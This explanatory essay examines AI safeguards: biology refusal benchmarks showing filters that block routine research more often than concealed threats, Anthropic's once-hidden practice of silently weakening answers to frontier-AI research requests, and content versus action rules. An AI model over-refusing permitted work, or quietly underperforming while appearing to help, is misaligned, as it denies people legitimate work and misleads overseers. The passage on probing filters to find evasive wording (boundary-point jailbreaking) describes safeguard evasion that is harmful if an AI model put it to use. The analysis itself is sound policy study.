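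Part of the evidence was a small trial in which people planned on paper how to acquire a biological weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without AI, and participants with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. A laboratory trial by Anthropic with eight participants found no evidence of uplift.

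*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) summarizes developers' assessments of later models. Anthropic applies equivalent protections to Claude Opus 4.8 because it could plausibly help people with a basic technical background make known biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached a higher threshold, which concerns helping experts create new biological weapons. OpenAI puts GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for biology and chemistry, for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It first used this category in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level but still added precautions.

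For Fable 5, Anthropic went further and said that its own assessments showed significant uplift. Its August 2026 explanation gave no figures to support this claim, and outsiders have had trouble checking it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because its filters blocked their test questions or sent them to a weaker model.

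A developer can also ask whether its model adds to what is already available. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether Beam helped novices plan an attack more than Kimi K3 did, an existing model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant. Comparing a model with existing models makes its release easier to justify than comparing it with the internet, and easier still each time a developer releases a more capable model.

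### Why filters follow the wording

To build its biology classifier, Anthropic writes rules that separate permitted content from content it wants to block. It then produces training examples that fit the rules and trains a small model on them. The classifier is meant to flag harmful and dual-use requests, plus a safety margin of requests that are very probably harmless. A wider margin catches more threats but blocks more harmless questions. Fable 5 launched with a very wide margin.

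A filter like this has to classify a request quickly, often before the main model has started working. Wording is the easiest thing to check, but words like "pathogen" and "toxin" are as common in medicine as in weapons research. A request can also be dangerous even if its wording is harmless. For example, a user might ask how to produce a protein and describe it only through an attached data file. If the file contains the sequence of a toxin, the filter would have to work out what the protein does to detect the danger.

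*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this problem. Fourteen experts wrote 46 tasks that conceal a hazard, including one like the example above, and adapted 61 routine tasks from published research. One routine task is to design molecules that bind to a snake toxin, as an antivenom developer might. The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI and agent software, which lets the model open files and use tools. Each combination attempted every task three times.

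The combinations refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the concealed threats. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than concealed threats. Claude Opus models refused the most of both. Most refusals came from the developer's filter rather than the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.5, for example, declined only 4% of the routine tasks itself, but OpenAI's filter blocked another 40% before the model could respond.

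These results partly reflect how the experts wrote the tasks. The routine tasks were full of alarming words, while the experts tried to keep such words out of the concealed threats. The test therefore shows a weakness that a well-informed attacker could exploit, but it doesn't measure how often filters catch attackers who ask openly.

Wintermute and colleagues also point out that combinations that refused more routine tasks refused more concealed threats (a correlation of 0.91), and they take this as a sign that wording triggers both kinds of refusal. This is weak evidence, because differences in how strict the filters are would produce a similar correlation whatever the filters responded to. The higher refusal rate for routine tasks, which contained more alarming words, is better evidence.

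Better reasoning might help models catch concealed threats. When the researchers asked the models to judge whether a task was safe instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected about 15% to 20% of these threats, up from 13%. But the filters blocked so many requests that the models had few left to judge. The extra caution also affected routine tasks. In one combination, GPT-5.5 rejected 20% of them, in addition to the 40% that the filter blocked.

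### Why a high refusal rate doesn't make a model safe

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) measured whether models refuse dangerous requests more often than harmless ones, since a model that refused everything would catch every dangerous request but be useless to biologists. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each, 141 prompts in all. The versions of a task differ only in the target, which is a human protein in the first, a protein from a serious pathogen in the second, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms in the third. In May 2026, they gave each prompt to 19 models, five times per model. They also wrote 15 requests with an openly harmful aim, which any model should refuse.

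The table has results for eight of the models and leaves out the middle version of the tasks.

| Model | Refused with harmless target | Refused with most dangerous target | Difference in percentage points | Refused when openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 | 100% |
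| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 | 96.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3 | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4 | 1.3% |

Kimi K2.6 would rank as the safest model by overall refusal rate, at 94.6%, but only because it refused nearly everything, whatever the target. Weidener and colleagues prefer the difference in the fourth column, which is called Youden's J when written as a fraction. Grok 4.20 ranks first on that measure, although it is only seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 did much worse than Opus 4.6. The older model already refused every prompt with the most dangerous targets, so the newer model's extra refusals fell almost entirely on harmless work.

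The Claude refusals probably came from a filter, since 99.8% of them gave the same kind of reason. Anthropic's safeguards seem to respond to what the user wants to make as well as to the names of pathogens. Even with harmless human proteins, the Claude models refused 84% of requests to design an enzyme but only 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure. However, Weidener and colleagues did not reword the prompts to rule out an effect of particular keywords.

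The main weakness of this test is that a model shouldn't necessarily refuse the prompts with dangerous targets. One is a request for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step toward a treatment. Grok's score goes up when it refuses such requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17% of these prompts and 96% of the openly harmful ones. If we compare harmless prompts with openly harmful ones, Gemini's score rises from 0.13 to 0.92, which moves it up to second place behind Grok. A biologist who studies dangerous toxins to develop treatments has good reason to prefer Gemini's pattern of refusals.

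Refusal rates also leave out partial answers. Nine of the 18 leading models often helped with part of a task involving a dangerous target while adding warnings or omitting details. Weidener and colleagues did not assess whether these answers would help an attacker.

### What to refuse, reserve and permit

Marshall and colleagues start from the question of what a model should refuse. Fifteen experts wrote BioTIER's 542 prompts, which fall into three groups:

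- **Refuse:** 249 prompts on the narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. Developers should refuse these for nearly everyone and remove the underlying material from training data.
- **Reserve:** 149 prompts on dual-use research, which developers should answer only for verified scientists.
- **Permit:** 144 prompts on related biology, which models should always answer. Many of them are basic or educational questions about sensitive subjects.

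The researchers tested 52 models from ten developers with the access an ordinary, unverified user would have, so a model did well if it refused the first two groups of prompts and answered the third. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the restricted prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%. Sonnet 4.6 also answered the smallest share of permitted questions, 76.3%, while most models answered more than 98%. But stricter models didn't always answer far fewer permitted questions. Grok 4.20 refused 80% of the restricted prompts and still answered over 95% of the permitted ones.

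Developers can also change these limits without releasing a new model, so a biologist who relies on published scores could be using outdated figures. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models in July 2026, weeks after the first run, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of restricted prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, with hardly any effect on permitted questions. Nearly all its refusals now came from a filter outside the model, whereas none had before. GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67% to 52% and Grok 4.20's from 80% to 68%, while Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at 95%.

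The test also exposed gaps in strict filters. Most models answered every prompt on one of the highest-risk topics, which the researchers keep secret, and even the four best Claude models answered many of those prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts at least some of the time.

### Where the three tests disagree

All three studies found that Claude models were among the strictest and often blocked legitimate work, but the studies differ greatly on how much. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% of the harmless tasks in RefusalBench but only 21% of the permitted questions in BioTIER. RefusalBench's tasks are requests for detailed design protocols, while BioTIER's permitted questions are generally shorter and more conceptual. The results suggest that the limits affect working protein designers much more than students.

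The results for Kimi K2.6 are harder to reconcile. It refused nearly everything in RefusalBench, including harmless tasks, but fewer than 30% of the restricted prompts in BioTIER. The prompts differ, but probably not enough to explain such a gap. Weidener and colleagues reached most non-Anthropic models through intermediary services, which may apply their own filters or settings. In a follow-up test, the team also found that different instructions changed the refusal rates of the non-Anthropic models by 27 to 87 percentage points.

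None of the studies tested Fable 5, whose biology filter was broader at launch than those on earlier Claude models. None tested jailbreaks either, so a high score does not mean a determined attacker would fail. Tests also can't determine how much research is worth blocking to prevent a rare disaster. Wintermute and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest different limits for a public chatbot and a service for verified scientists.

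### Complaints from scientists after June 2026

Scientists began complaining soon after Anthropic released Fable 5. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory for Genomic Medicine, wrote that the model flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Another user asked Anthropic to allow work on laboratory management software that involved no research. These are individual reports, but they are consistent with the filter's design, which was deliberately broad at launch.

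Silicon Canals reported that Anthropic again conceded the safeguards were too strict and said it was working on better classifiers. On August 7, it introduced a retrained classifier with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses. In Anthropic's own tests, about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to a weaker model. Users could now get help with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons, and doctors could ask more clinical questions.

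According to the website Noqta, the change reduced fallbacks of all kinds by 67% in the Claude app but by only 17% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in both, they had made up nearly four fifths of all fallbacks in the app. The old filter was therefore a problem for many ordinary users as well as for scientists.

Anthropic did not publish a false positive rate with the update, and the drop in fallbacks does not measure one. Anthropic later described the rate for biology as comparatively low, but that depends on what it counts as a mistake. It still intends to block virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the filter is working as planned when it stops a vaccine researcher. The August change did little for scientists in these fields, whom Anthropic wants to serve through verified access instead.

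### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

Biologists had already argued about withholding dangerous details in 2011, when two research groups studied the bird flu virus H5N1. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison created versions that spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in flu research. Both groups hoped to help health officials recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses. Fouchier submitted his results to *Science*, and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

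In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the main findings without the details that would let others repeat the work. The government passed the recommendation to the journals, but it was not binding. The journals were willing to consider it if officials found a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them. Nobody came up with a workable system in time, and in February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favored publishing the papers in full.

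The board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its position, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Fouchier also needed an export license from the Dutch government, which granted it in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with the methods included.

The flu researchers could answer the board's objections and revise their papers, and other experts could challenge the board's advice before the journals decided. A biologist blocked by a filter has no similar chance to contest the decision, because the developer writes the rule and software applies it within seconds. But less depends on each block. The journals were deciding whether to release new findings, while a biologist refused by Claude can often find the same information in a published paper or get it from another model.

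Redaction failed in 2012 largely because there was no practical way to share the details with selected scientists. BioTIER's middle group depends on solving the same problem. Marshall and colleagues warn that users could share their credentials and that checking someone's identity does not reveal their intentions.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting some new data before anyone can train a model on it. The proposal would leave the vast majority of biological data open and divide the rest into four levels, with the tightest controls on data about changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous. Approved scientists could analyze the most sensitive data on secure computers without taking copies away. During a major outbreak, the government would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen responsible, so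 that scientists everywhere could work on it.

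## May a developer limit AI research by others?

Anthropic also limits how much Claude Fable 5 helps people build frontier (most advanced) models, although its own staff use the same underlying model in their work. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic hid this limit from affected users. It stopped hiding the limit within two days but kept it in place.

### How the hidden limit became visible

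In its launch announcement on June 9, Anthropic mentioned filters for only three areas (cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation) and promised to tell users about every fallback to Claude Opus 4.8. It described a fourth area only on page 13 of its 319-page *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic has since replaced that passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the announcement, reproduces it.

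In the original passage, Anthropic announced it would "limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM development", where LLM stands for large language model. Its examples were "building pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, or ML accelerator design". Pretraining is the first major stage of training, distributed training splits the work among many chips, and accelerators are chips designed for machine learning (ML).

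Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less well and without notifying the user. Anthropic said it could weaken the answers by altering the prompt, retraining a small part of the model, or using steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behavior in a chosen direction. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

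*Claude Fable5 is allowed to sabotage your app if you're a competitor* (Ready) drew attention to the passage. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) believed it was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the critics included AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic.

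On June 10, Anthropic told reporters that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice each time, and API customers would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic revised the system card the next day.

The limit is still in force, although a US government order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 for all customers in the meantime, as Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* recounts. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the limit applies to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and flagged requests now go to Claude Opus 5. The current examples of restricted work are distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design, and kernels for certain non-standard chips. Kernels are the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip. Anthropic has also put similar classifiers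 on Opus 5.5 but not on Opus 5, as its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main stated reason is the risk of helping other developers build systems as dangerous as its own without equally strong safeguards, though it is uncertain how severe this risk is. It also notes that its terms already forbid people to use Claude to build competing models. A filter can also stop people who are willing to break those terms, which a contract alone cannot do.

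The filter against distillation doesn't address this concern, because a rival that copies nothing could still use Fable 5 to engineer its own training system.

Anthropic also cited national security after the backlash. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, quotes a spokesperson whose example was foreign adversaries using Claude to optimize their own chips. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* had already inferred from the original passage that Anthropic was worried about rivals in China. National security fits the current rule on kernels for non-standard chips, but it doesn't explain why the filter also applies to American universities and companies.

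Anthropic also argues in the system card that if Claude had harmful goals of its own, it could do the most damage to AI research by undermining work at another frontier developer, where Anthropic cannot monitor it well. The limit gives other frontier developers less reason to use Fable 5 for AI research. Anthropic considers it unlikely that the model has such goals.

The safety reason is in some tension with Anthropic's assessment of the model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without some of the filters, was not close to replacing its researchers and had not dramatically sped up its progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, noted that Anthropic still treats the model's help to rivals as a safety threat. Both positions can be right, because a model can speed up research without replacing the researchers. But the same help speeds up Anthropic, whose staff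 have used Mythos 5 extensively. The safety reason therefore depends on Anthropic being more careful than the developers it restricts.

### The objection to secrecy

A researcher who knows that a filter has blocked a request can reword it, use another model or complain. But suppose a university group asks Fable 5 why its training runs keep failing and gets a plausible but deliberately weakened answer. The group might spend weeks following bad advice or give up on a good idea. It couldn't tell the weakened answer from an ordinary mistake, so it couldn't correct for the weakening.

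Anthropic had disclosed that the limit existed, but users could not tell when it applied, so doubt spread far beyond the 0.03% of traffic it affected. The essay on silent safeguards reports that many people working on AI safety did not know whether their own research would trigger the limit and hesitated to use Fable 5 at all. Mowshowitz argued that worry among the users behind 3% of requests would do much more harm than a visible filter affecting 0.3%.

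Secrecy also makes a filter harder to improve. Users' complaints had helped Anthropic reduce mistaken blocks, but users can't report a block they don't know about. A developer could also widen a hidden limit without anyone noticing.

Many AI safety researchers complained more specifically that Anthropic, with the hidden limit, had deliberately produced behavior similar to a danger they study. They worry that a model could pretend to help while secretly doing worse work, which would be hard to detect. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, called a model that becomes less capable without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI".

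In Anthropic's defense, Mowshowitz pointed out that every AI company trains its models to hold back in ways users can't see. But that training affects every user, so outsiders can measure it by testing. The June limit applied only to certain requests, so a researcher could not rely on the model's general test scores for work close to what the limit covered. Mowshowitz supported the limit but thought the secrecy was unacceptable.

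### The objection to self-interest

After Anthropic made the limit visible, the complaint that it reserves for itself a use it denies to its rivals still applied. Lambert welcomed the change but still thought Anthropic had broken researchers' trust. He had described the original release as a mix of reasonable safety policies and "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics". Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

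Anthropic had a clear commercial interest in the limit, having confidentially filed shortly before the launch to go public. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the hidden limit strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these abilities in a few companies slows science. If Fable 5 does speed up AI development, withholding that help makes it harder for academics and smaller developers to catch up.

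Mowshowitz replied that a company may legitimately refuse to let others use its product to build a competitor, whether its motive is safety, competition or both. He also thought critics should compare Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, which remained available to everyone, because Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 to the public without the extra safeguards. This is a good defense of Anthropic's right to decide what it sells, but it gives outsiders no reason to believe that the limit makes AI safer.

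Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the nonprofit research group fast.ai, argued that the safe policy is the opposite of Anthropic's. He was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI to build better AI, which then helps them build the next version. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes his proposal that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else gets access. The others could then catch up, but the leader would not use its advantage to pull further ahead, so Howard concluded that the frontier would "by definition" stop advancing. Under Anthropic's policy, he argued, the frontier advances and the imbalance of power grows.

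His conclusion holds only until somebody overtakes the leader. A rival could combine the leader's model with its own methods, build a better model and take the lead. Howard's rule would then require the rival to stop, but a company that had never accepted the rule would carry on. The proposal therefore needs every developer that might take the lead to agree to it. It would also help more companies build very capable models, including companies with weak safeguards, which Anthropic says it wants to avoid.

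This reply supports keeping the model from rivals, but not Anthropic's own use of it. In the system card, Anthropic also expresses concern about the overall pace of AI development. If that were its main reason for the limit, it would have grounds to restrict its own research too. Howard's argument is therefore strong against the idea that the limit slows AI down, but weaker against the narrower aim of holding back less careful developers.

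### Why the visible filter blocks more

A notice helps honest users, but it also helps people who want to evade the filter. They can send many versions of a request, see which ones trigger a notice, and gradually find wording that gets through. The UK government's AI Security Institute has published an automated method of this kind, called boundary-point jailbreaking. It can find universal jailbreaks against the type of classifier that Anthropic uses. An attack is much harder to improve when the only sign of failure is a slightly worse answer.

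Anthropic said it hid the limit because an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives, according to a statement quoted by Willison. A visible safeguard has to withstand probing, so it also has to catch harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback* quotes a spokesperson as saying that a visible safeguard "needs to cast a wider net", and reports that the spokesperson acknowledged it would wrongly flag more requests.

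How many more is unclear, because Anthropic removed the 0.03% estimate from its description of the limit when it revised the system card and did not give a new one there. One reader of the essay on silent safeguards said that Fable 5 had switched to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine learning paper. The reader thought the work was still good and would not have noticed the switch without being told. This is only one case, but it suggests that a visible fallback can be only a minor hindrance to a researcher.

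*Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for API customers, acknowledges that harmless machine learning work can trigger the filter. Anthropic reports a low volume of false positives for this category, but this figure, like its other averages, may mainly reflect how few customers do such work.

The essay also points out a weakness in the case for secrecy. If hidden limits are harder to evade, they should be even more useful against hackers and people who want to make biological weapons, yet Anthropic used visible fallback in those areas from the start.

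### Clauses against building competing models

Anthropic's contract restricted this work before the company added a filter. Its consumer terms forbid using its services to develop competing products, including to "develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". On a broad reading, this could cover a student who trains a small model for a class. The essay calls the clause "absurdly broad". The filter covers far fewer tasks, but it can block a researcher who does not intend to compete with Anthropic.

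OpenAI, Meta and xAI have similar clauses, but DeepSeek does not. Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such restrictions are standard across the industry. Henderson and Lemley doubted that courts would enforce them, but a filter doesn't depend on a court, so it can protect a company from competition even where a lawsuit might not.

### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

Outsiders can examine how a company designs a rule, even though they can't observe its motives. A safety reason is more credible if the developer accepts the same limit on its own work, publishes the rule, and lets others check how it is applied.

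| | Binds the developer's own research? | Public? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden limit of June 9 | No | The policy was public, but users got no notice | No |
| Visible limit | No | Yes, with a notice for each fallback | Partly, because users see only their own blocks |
| Clause against competing models | No | Yes | Only where enforcement becomes public |
| Howard's proposal | Yes, for the leading developer | Yes, if developers publish the agreement | Only with access to the company's internal work |

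A developer that fails the first test can still be sincere. It may need its best model to study risks and build safeguards, and it may have good reason to trust its own security more than an outsider's. Howard's proposal passes the first test but would be hard to verify, because outsiders can't see which models a company's researchers use.

Anthropic says it is worried about developers without adequate safeguards. A rule based on that worry would allow exceptions for researchers who can show that their work is safe. Anthropic has verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but it offers none for AI research in its guidance on these filters. It also tells API customers that the cybersecurity and biology blocks prevent harm, but that the block on frontier research prevents help with "competing AI models", which its commercial terms restrict. That wording doesn't disprove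 the safety reason, but it describes a rule against competitors, however careful they are.

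## Can rules target actions instead of content?

Anthropic's filter on AI research responds to the kind of work a user requests, so it blocks careful and careless developers alike. An AI company could instead restrict what people do with a model's answers, or who may have them. Rules about actions restrict free inquiry least. For example, a ban on breaking into computers still lets everyone learn how break-ins work. But these rules are hard to enforce, because a model usually has access only to what a user types, not to what the user does next.

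### Content, action and actor

Content rules apply to what is said, and action rules to what is done. Usage policies also contain actor rules, which allow or forbid a use depending on who the user is. For example, a policy may reserve a use for licensed doctors or verified companies.

| Clause | Basis | What the developer has to know to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| No erotic chats (Anthropic) | Content | Only the text |
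| No sexualizing of minors, even in fiction (Anthropic) | Content | Only the text |
| No "vulgar" content (DeepSeek) | Content | Only the text |
| No exploiting of flaws without the system owner's authorization (Anthropic) | Action | Who owns the system and what the owner agreed to |
| No fake reviews or networks of fake accounts (Anthropic) | Action | Where the text appears and under whose name |
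| No political campaigning or lobbying (OpenAI) | Action | What the user wants the text for |
| No access from unsupported regions, and none for people under a ban (Anthropic) | Actor | Who and where the user is |
| A qualified person must review medical advice before a patient relies on it (Anthropic) | Actor | Who reviewed it, and with what training or license |

Most of Anthropic's clauses are action rules, which depend on facts outside the conversation. Some also depend on who is acting. For example, users may not have Claude identify content to censor on behalf of a government, but the same section of the policy permits content moderation. If a forum owner and a ministry asked Claude to find the same insults in the same posts, only the ministry would break the rule.

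Developers often write a rule about actions but enforce it with a filter that checks only content. As a result, Fable 5's classifiers would probably flag a request from an engineer who wants to test their own company's web server, and for that engineer the rule works like a rule about content.

In 2025, Anthropic replaced its blanket ban on political content with limits on only deceptive or disruptive uses, as Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reported. Users had complained that the old rules were too broad and hindered legitimate research and writing. According to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), the same revision added a section on breaking into computers and networks. Anthropic was responding to the rapid progress of agents, which use tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions.

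### The argument for policing actions

The case for action rules has three premises and a conclusion:

- Most information has many uses, and most of those uses are harmless.
- Information does no harm until somebody takes a further step with it.
- Other people can stop that step or punish it afterwards.
- Developers should therefore leave information free and restrict harmful acts.

American free-speech law draws a related line between speech and conduct. How well the argument works depends on the case.

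If a student asks an AI model why mixing bleach and ammonia produces a toxic gas, the answer mostly helps people avoid an accident. Anyone who wanted to poison somebody would still have to carry out the act, and the police could investigate it like any other poisoning. All three premises hold in this case, and refusing to answer would protect almost nobody.

A working exploit has fewer uses than an explanation, although security testers need exploits all the time. Somebody still has to run the exploit against a system, but that may take only seconds. The system's owner can repair the flaw, and the police can arrest the intruder if they can identify and reach them, which is often difficult across borders. AI also leaves less time to respond. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, describes faster and broader attacks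 as a greater danger than mass-produced exploits.

When an agent breaks into a system, the model takes the harmful step. The user only has to set the goal, so there is no later human act to prevent. Blocking the agent is consistent with the argument for restricting actions instead of content, since the user can still ask how such attacks work. The developer can also apply this rule more easily, because it can observe the agent scanning a network or trying passwords instead of guessing what a question is for. But the developer still can't see whether the system's owner has agreed to a security test.

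Agents can also act in the physical world. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes systems that form hypotheses and test them with laboratory robots, and warns that they could connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. Anthropic's policy already has rules for such actions. If Claude controls equipment that mixes or dispenses hazardous materials and a human does not approve each step, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment's safety limits must also work independently of the model.

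A proof that breaks a cipher is harder to handle with rules that target actions instead of content. The proof is useful for repairing encryption and for mathematics, but if the attack is fast enough to run, it also gives an attacker nearly everything needed. The attacker doesn't need a laboratory or a flaw in a particular company's software, only a programmer who can turn the method into code. The attacker can then decrypt recorded messages on a private computer, where neither the victims nor the police would notice. Nobody can withdraw the method once it has spread. Anthropic bans work on such proofs even for verified security researchers, as Inquisitr's *Anthropic bars Claude from research to break encryption* (2026) noted.

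Engineering a virus takes long and difficult laboratory work, so information alone does no harm, and a supplier or colleague may notice the attempt. If nobody does, an arrest comes too late for the people who have already caught the virus. The argument for restricting actions instead of content therefore depends on someone noticing in time, and a developer that doubts this will happen has a reason to withhold the information.

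Developers can stop some misuse later by closing accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. The figure suggests that Anthropic can act on a large scale, but it doesn't show how often the company acted before someone was harmed. A ban also can't take back information the user already has.

Even if the argument's premises are all true, its conclusion doesn't automatically follow. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask a certain question wants to do harm, and that a filter can't tell which one. Blocking the question denies that person an answer, but it also denies one to the other 999. That isn't worth doing if the likely harm is a stolen password that the victim can change, but it may be if the likely harm is an epidemic. The argument is therefore strong for most subjects but weak where the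 damage would be enormous and permanent.

### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the AI researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave another reason not to rely on a model's refusals. They argued that whether an answer is safe usually depends on its context, which people who misuse a model can hide from it.

Phishing is their clearest example. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The text of the email can be ordinary because the malicious part is in the attachment, which the model never sees. So a model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails at all.

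Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about biology. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask general questions, such as how to keep cells alive in a laboratory, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to avoid ever helping. Even a model that never wrote anything false could help spread disinformation. They cited research that found true but misleading posts had increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones. A propagandist could therefore ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards.

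If they are right, filters will both block harmless requests and let misuse through. This prediction is consistent with the biology tests in which most models refused routine tasks more often than concealed threats.

Narayanan and Kapoor want most defenses placed where the harm would occur. For example, email scanners and lists of malicious websites work against phishing regardless of who or what wrote the message. They also expected detecting misuse afterwards to be much easier for developers than building safety into the model. An investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account, take time to decide, and use an actual attack as evidence of the user's intent, whereas a model has to respond to each request as it arrives. But this monitoring requires the developer to host the model and keep records of what people do with it, so users lose some privacy, and it doesn't work for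 open-weight models that users run on their own machines.

They allowed a few exceptions for content that is wrong whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. At first they also included sexual images of people who had not consented, but they withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the person in the image has consented. They still thought a developer could reasonably choose to refuse all nude images, because users would lose far less than if it refused all emails.

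*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Cullen disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't consider it useless to train models to refuse, so the disagreement is mainly about how often it makes sense to intervene in the model.

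A safeguard also doesn't have to understand the context to reduce risk. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues show how a developer could argue this with numbers. Their hypothetical developer has testers attack its safeguards, estimates how much effort it takes to evade them, and puts the estimate into a model of how much the AI assistant would help attackers. If evasion is slow enough, the remaining risk can be low even though some attackers succeed. A safeguard therefore doesn't have to recognize every misuse, but whether the model shows a low risk for a real developer depends on that developer's estimates.

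Models have also gained more context since 2024. An agent that can read a company's files, run commands and remember earlier work has much more information about its task than a chatbot that writes a single email. An attacker can still hide the purpose of the work by dividing it among several accounts or models. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore still strong when applied to a determined attacker, but weaker for a careless one who gives the agent access to everything.

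Moving defenses out of the model also shifts the burden from developers to other people. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that everyone now has to be more suspicious of realistic images, for example, while the developers keep the profits from their models. They think developers should bear part of this burden but see no legal way to require it.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

In 2025, OpenAI changed how it trains models to refuse requests. It had trained them to judge from a request whether the user had bad intentions, and then either help or refuse. Its new method, which it calls safe completions, trains them to assess how dangerous their answer would be and help as much as they safely can.

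OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes two stages of training. The model first learns from examples of reasoning about the company's written safety policies. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which each answer it tries receives a score. Unsafe answers lose points in proportion to how serious the danger is, and safe answers gain points for doing the task or helping indirectly, for example by offering a safer alternative.

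In the web server example, a model trained this way would not have to decide whether it was talking to the engineer or an intruder. It could give both the same answer, explaining the flaw and how to check the repair but leaving out a working exploit. This helps when the model can't tell them apart, but the engineer still wouldn't get the exploit.

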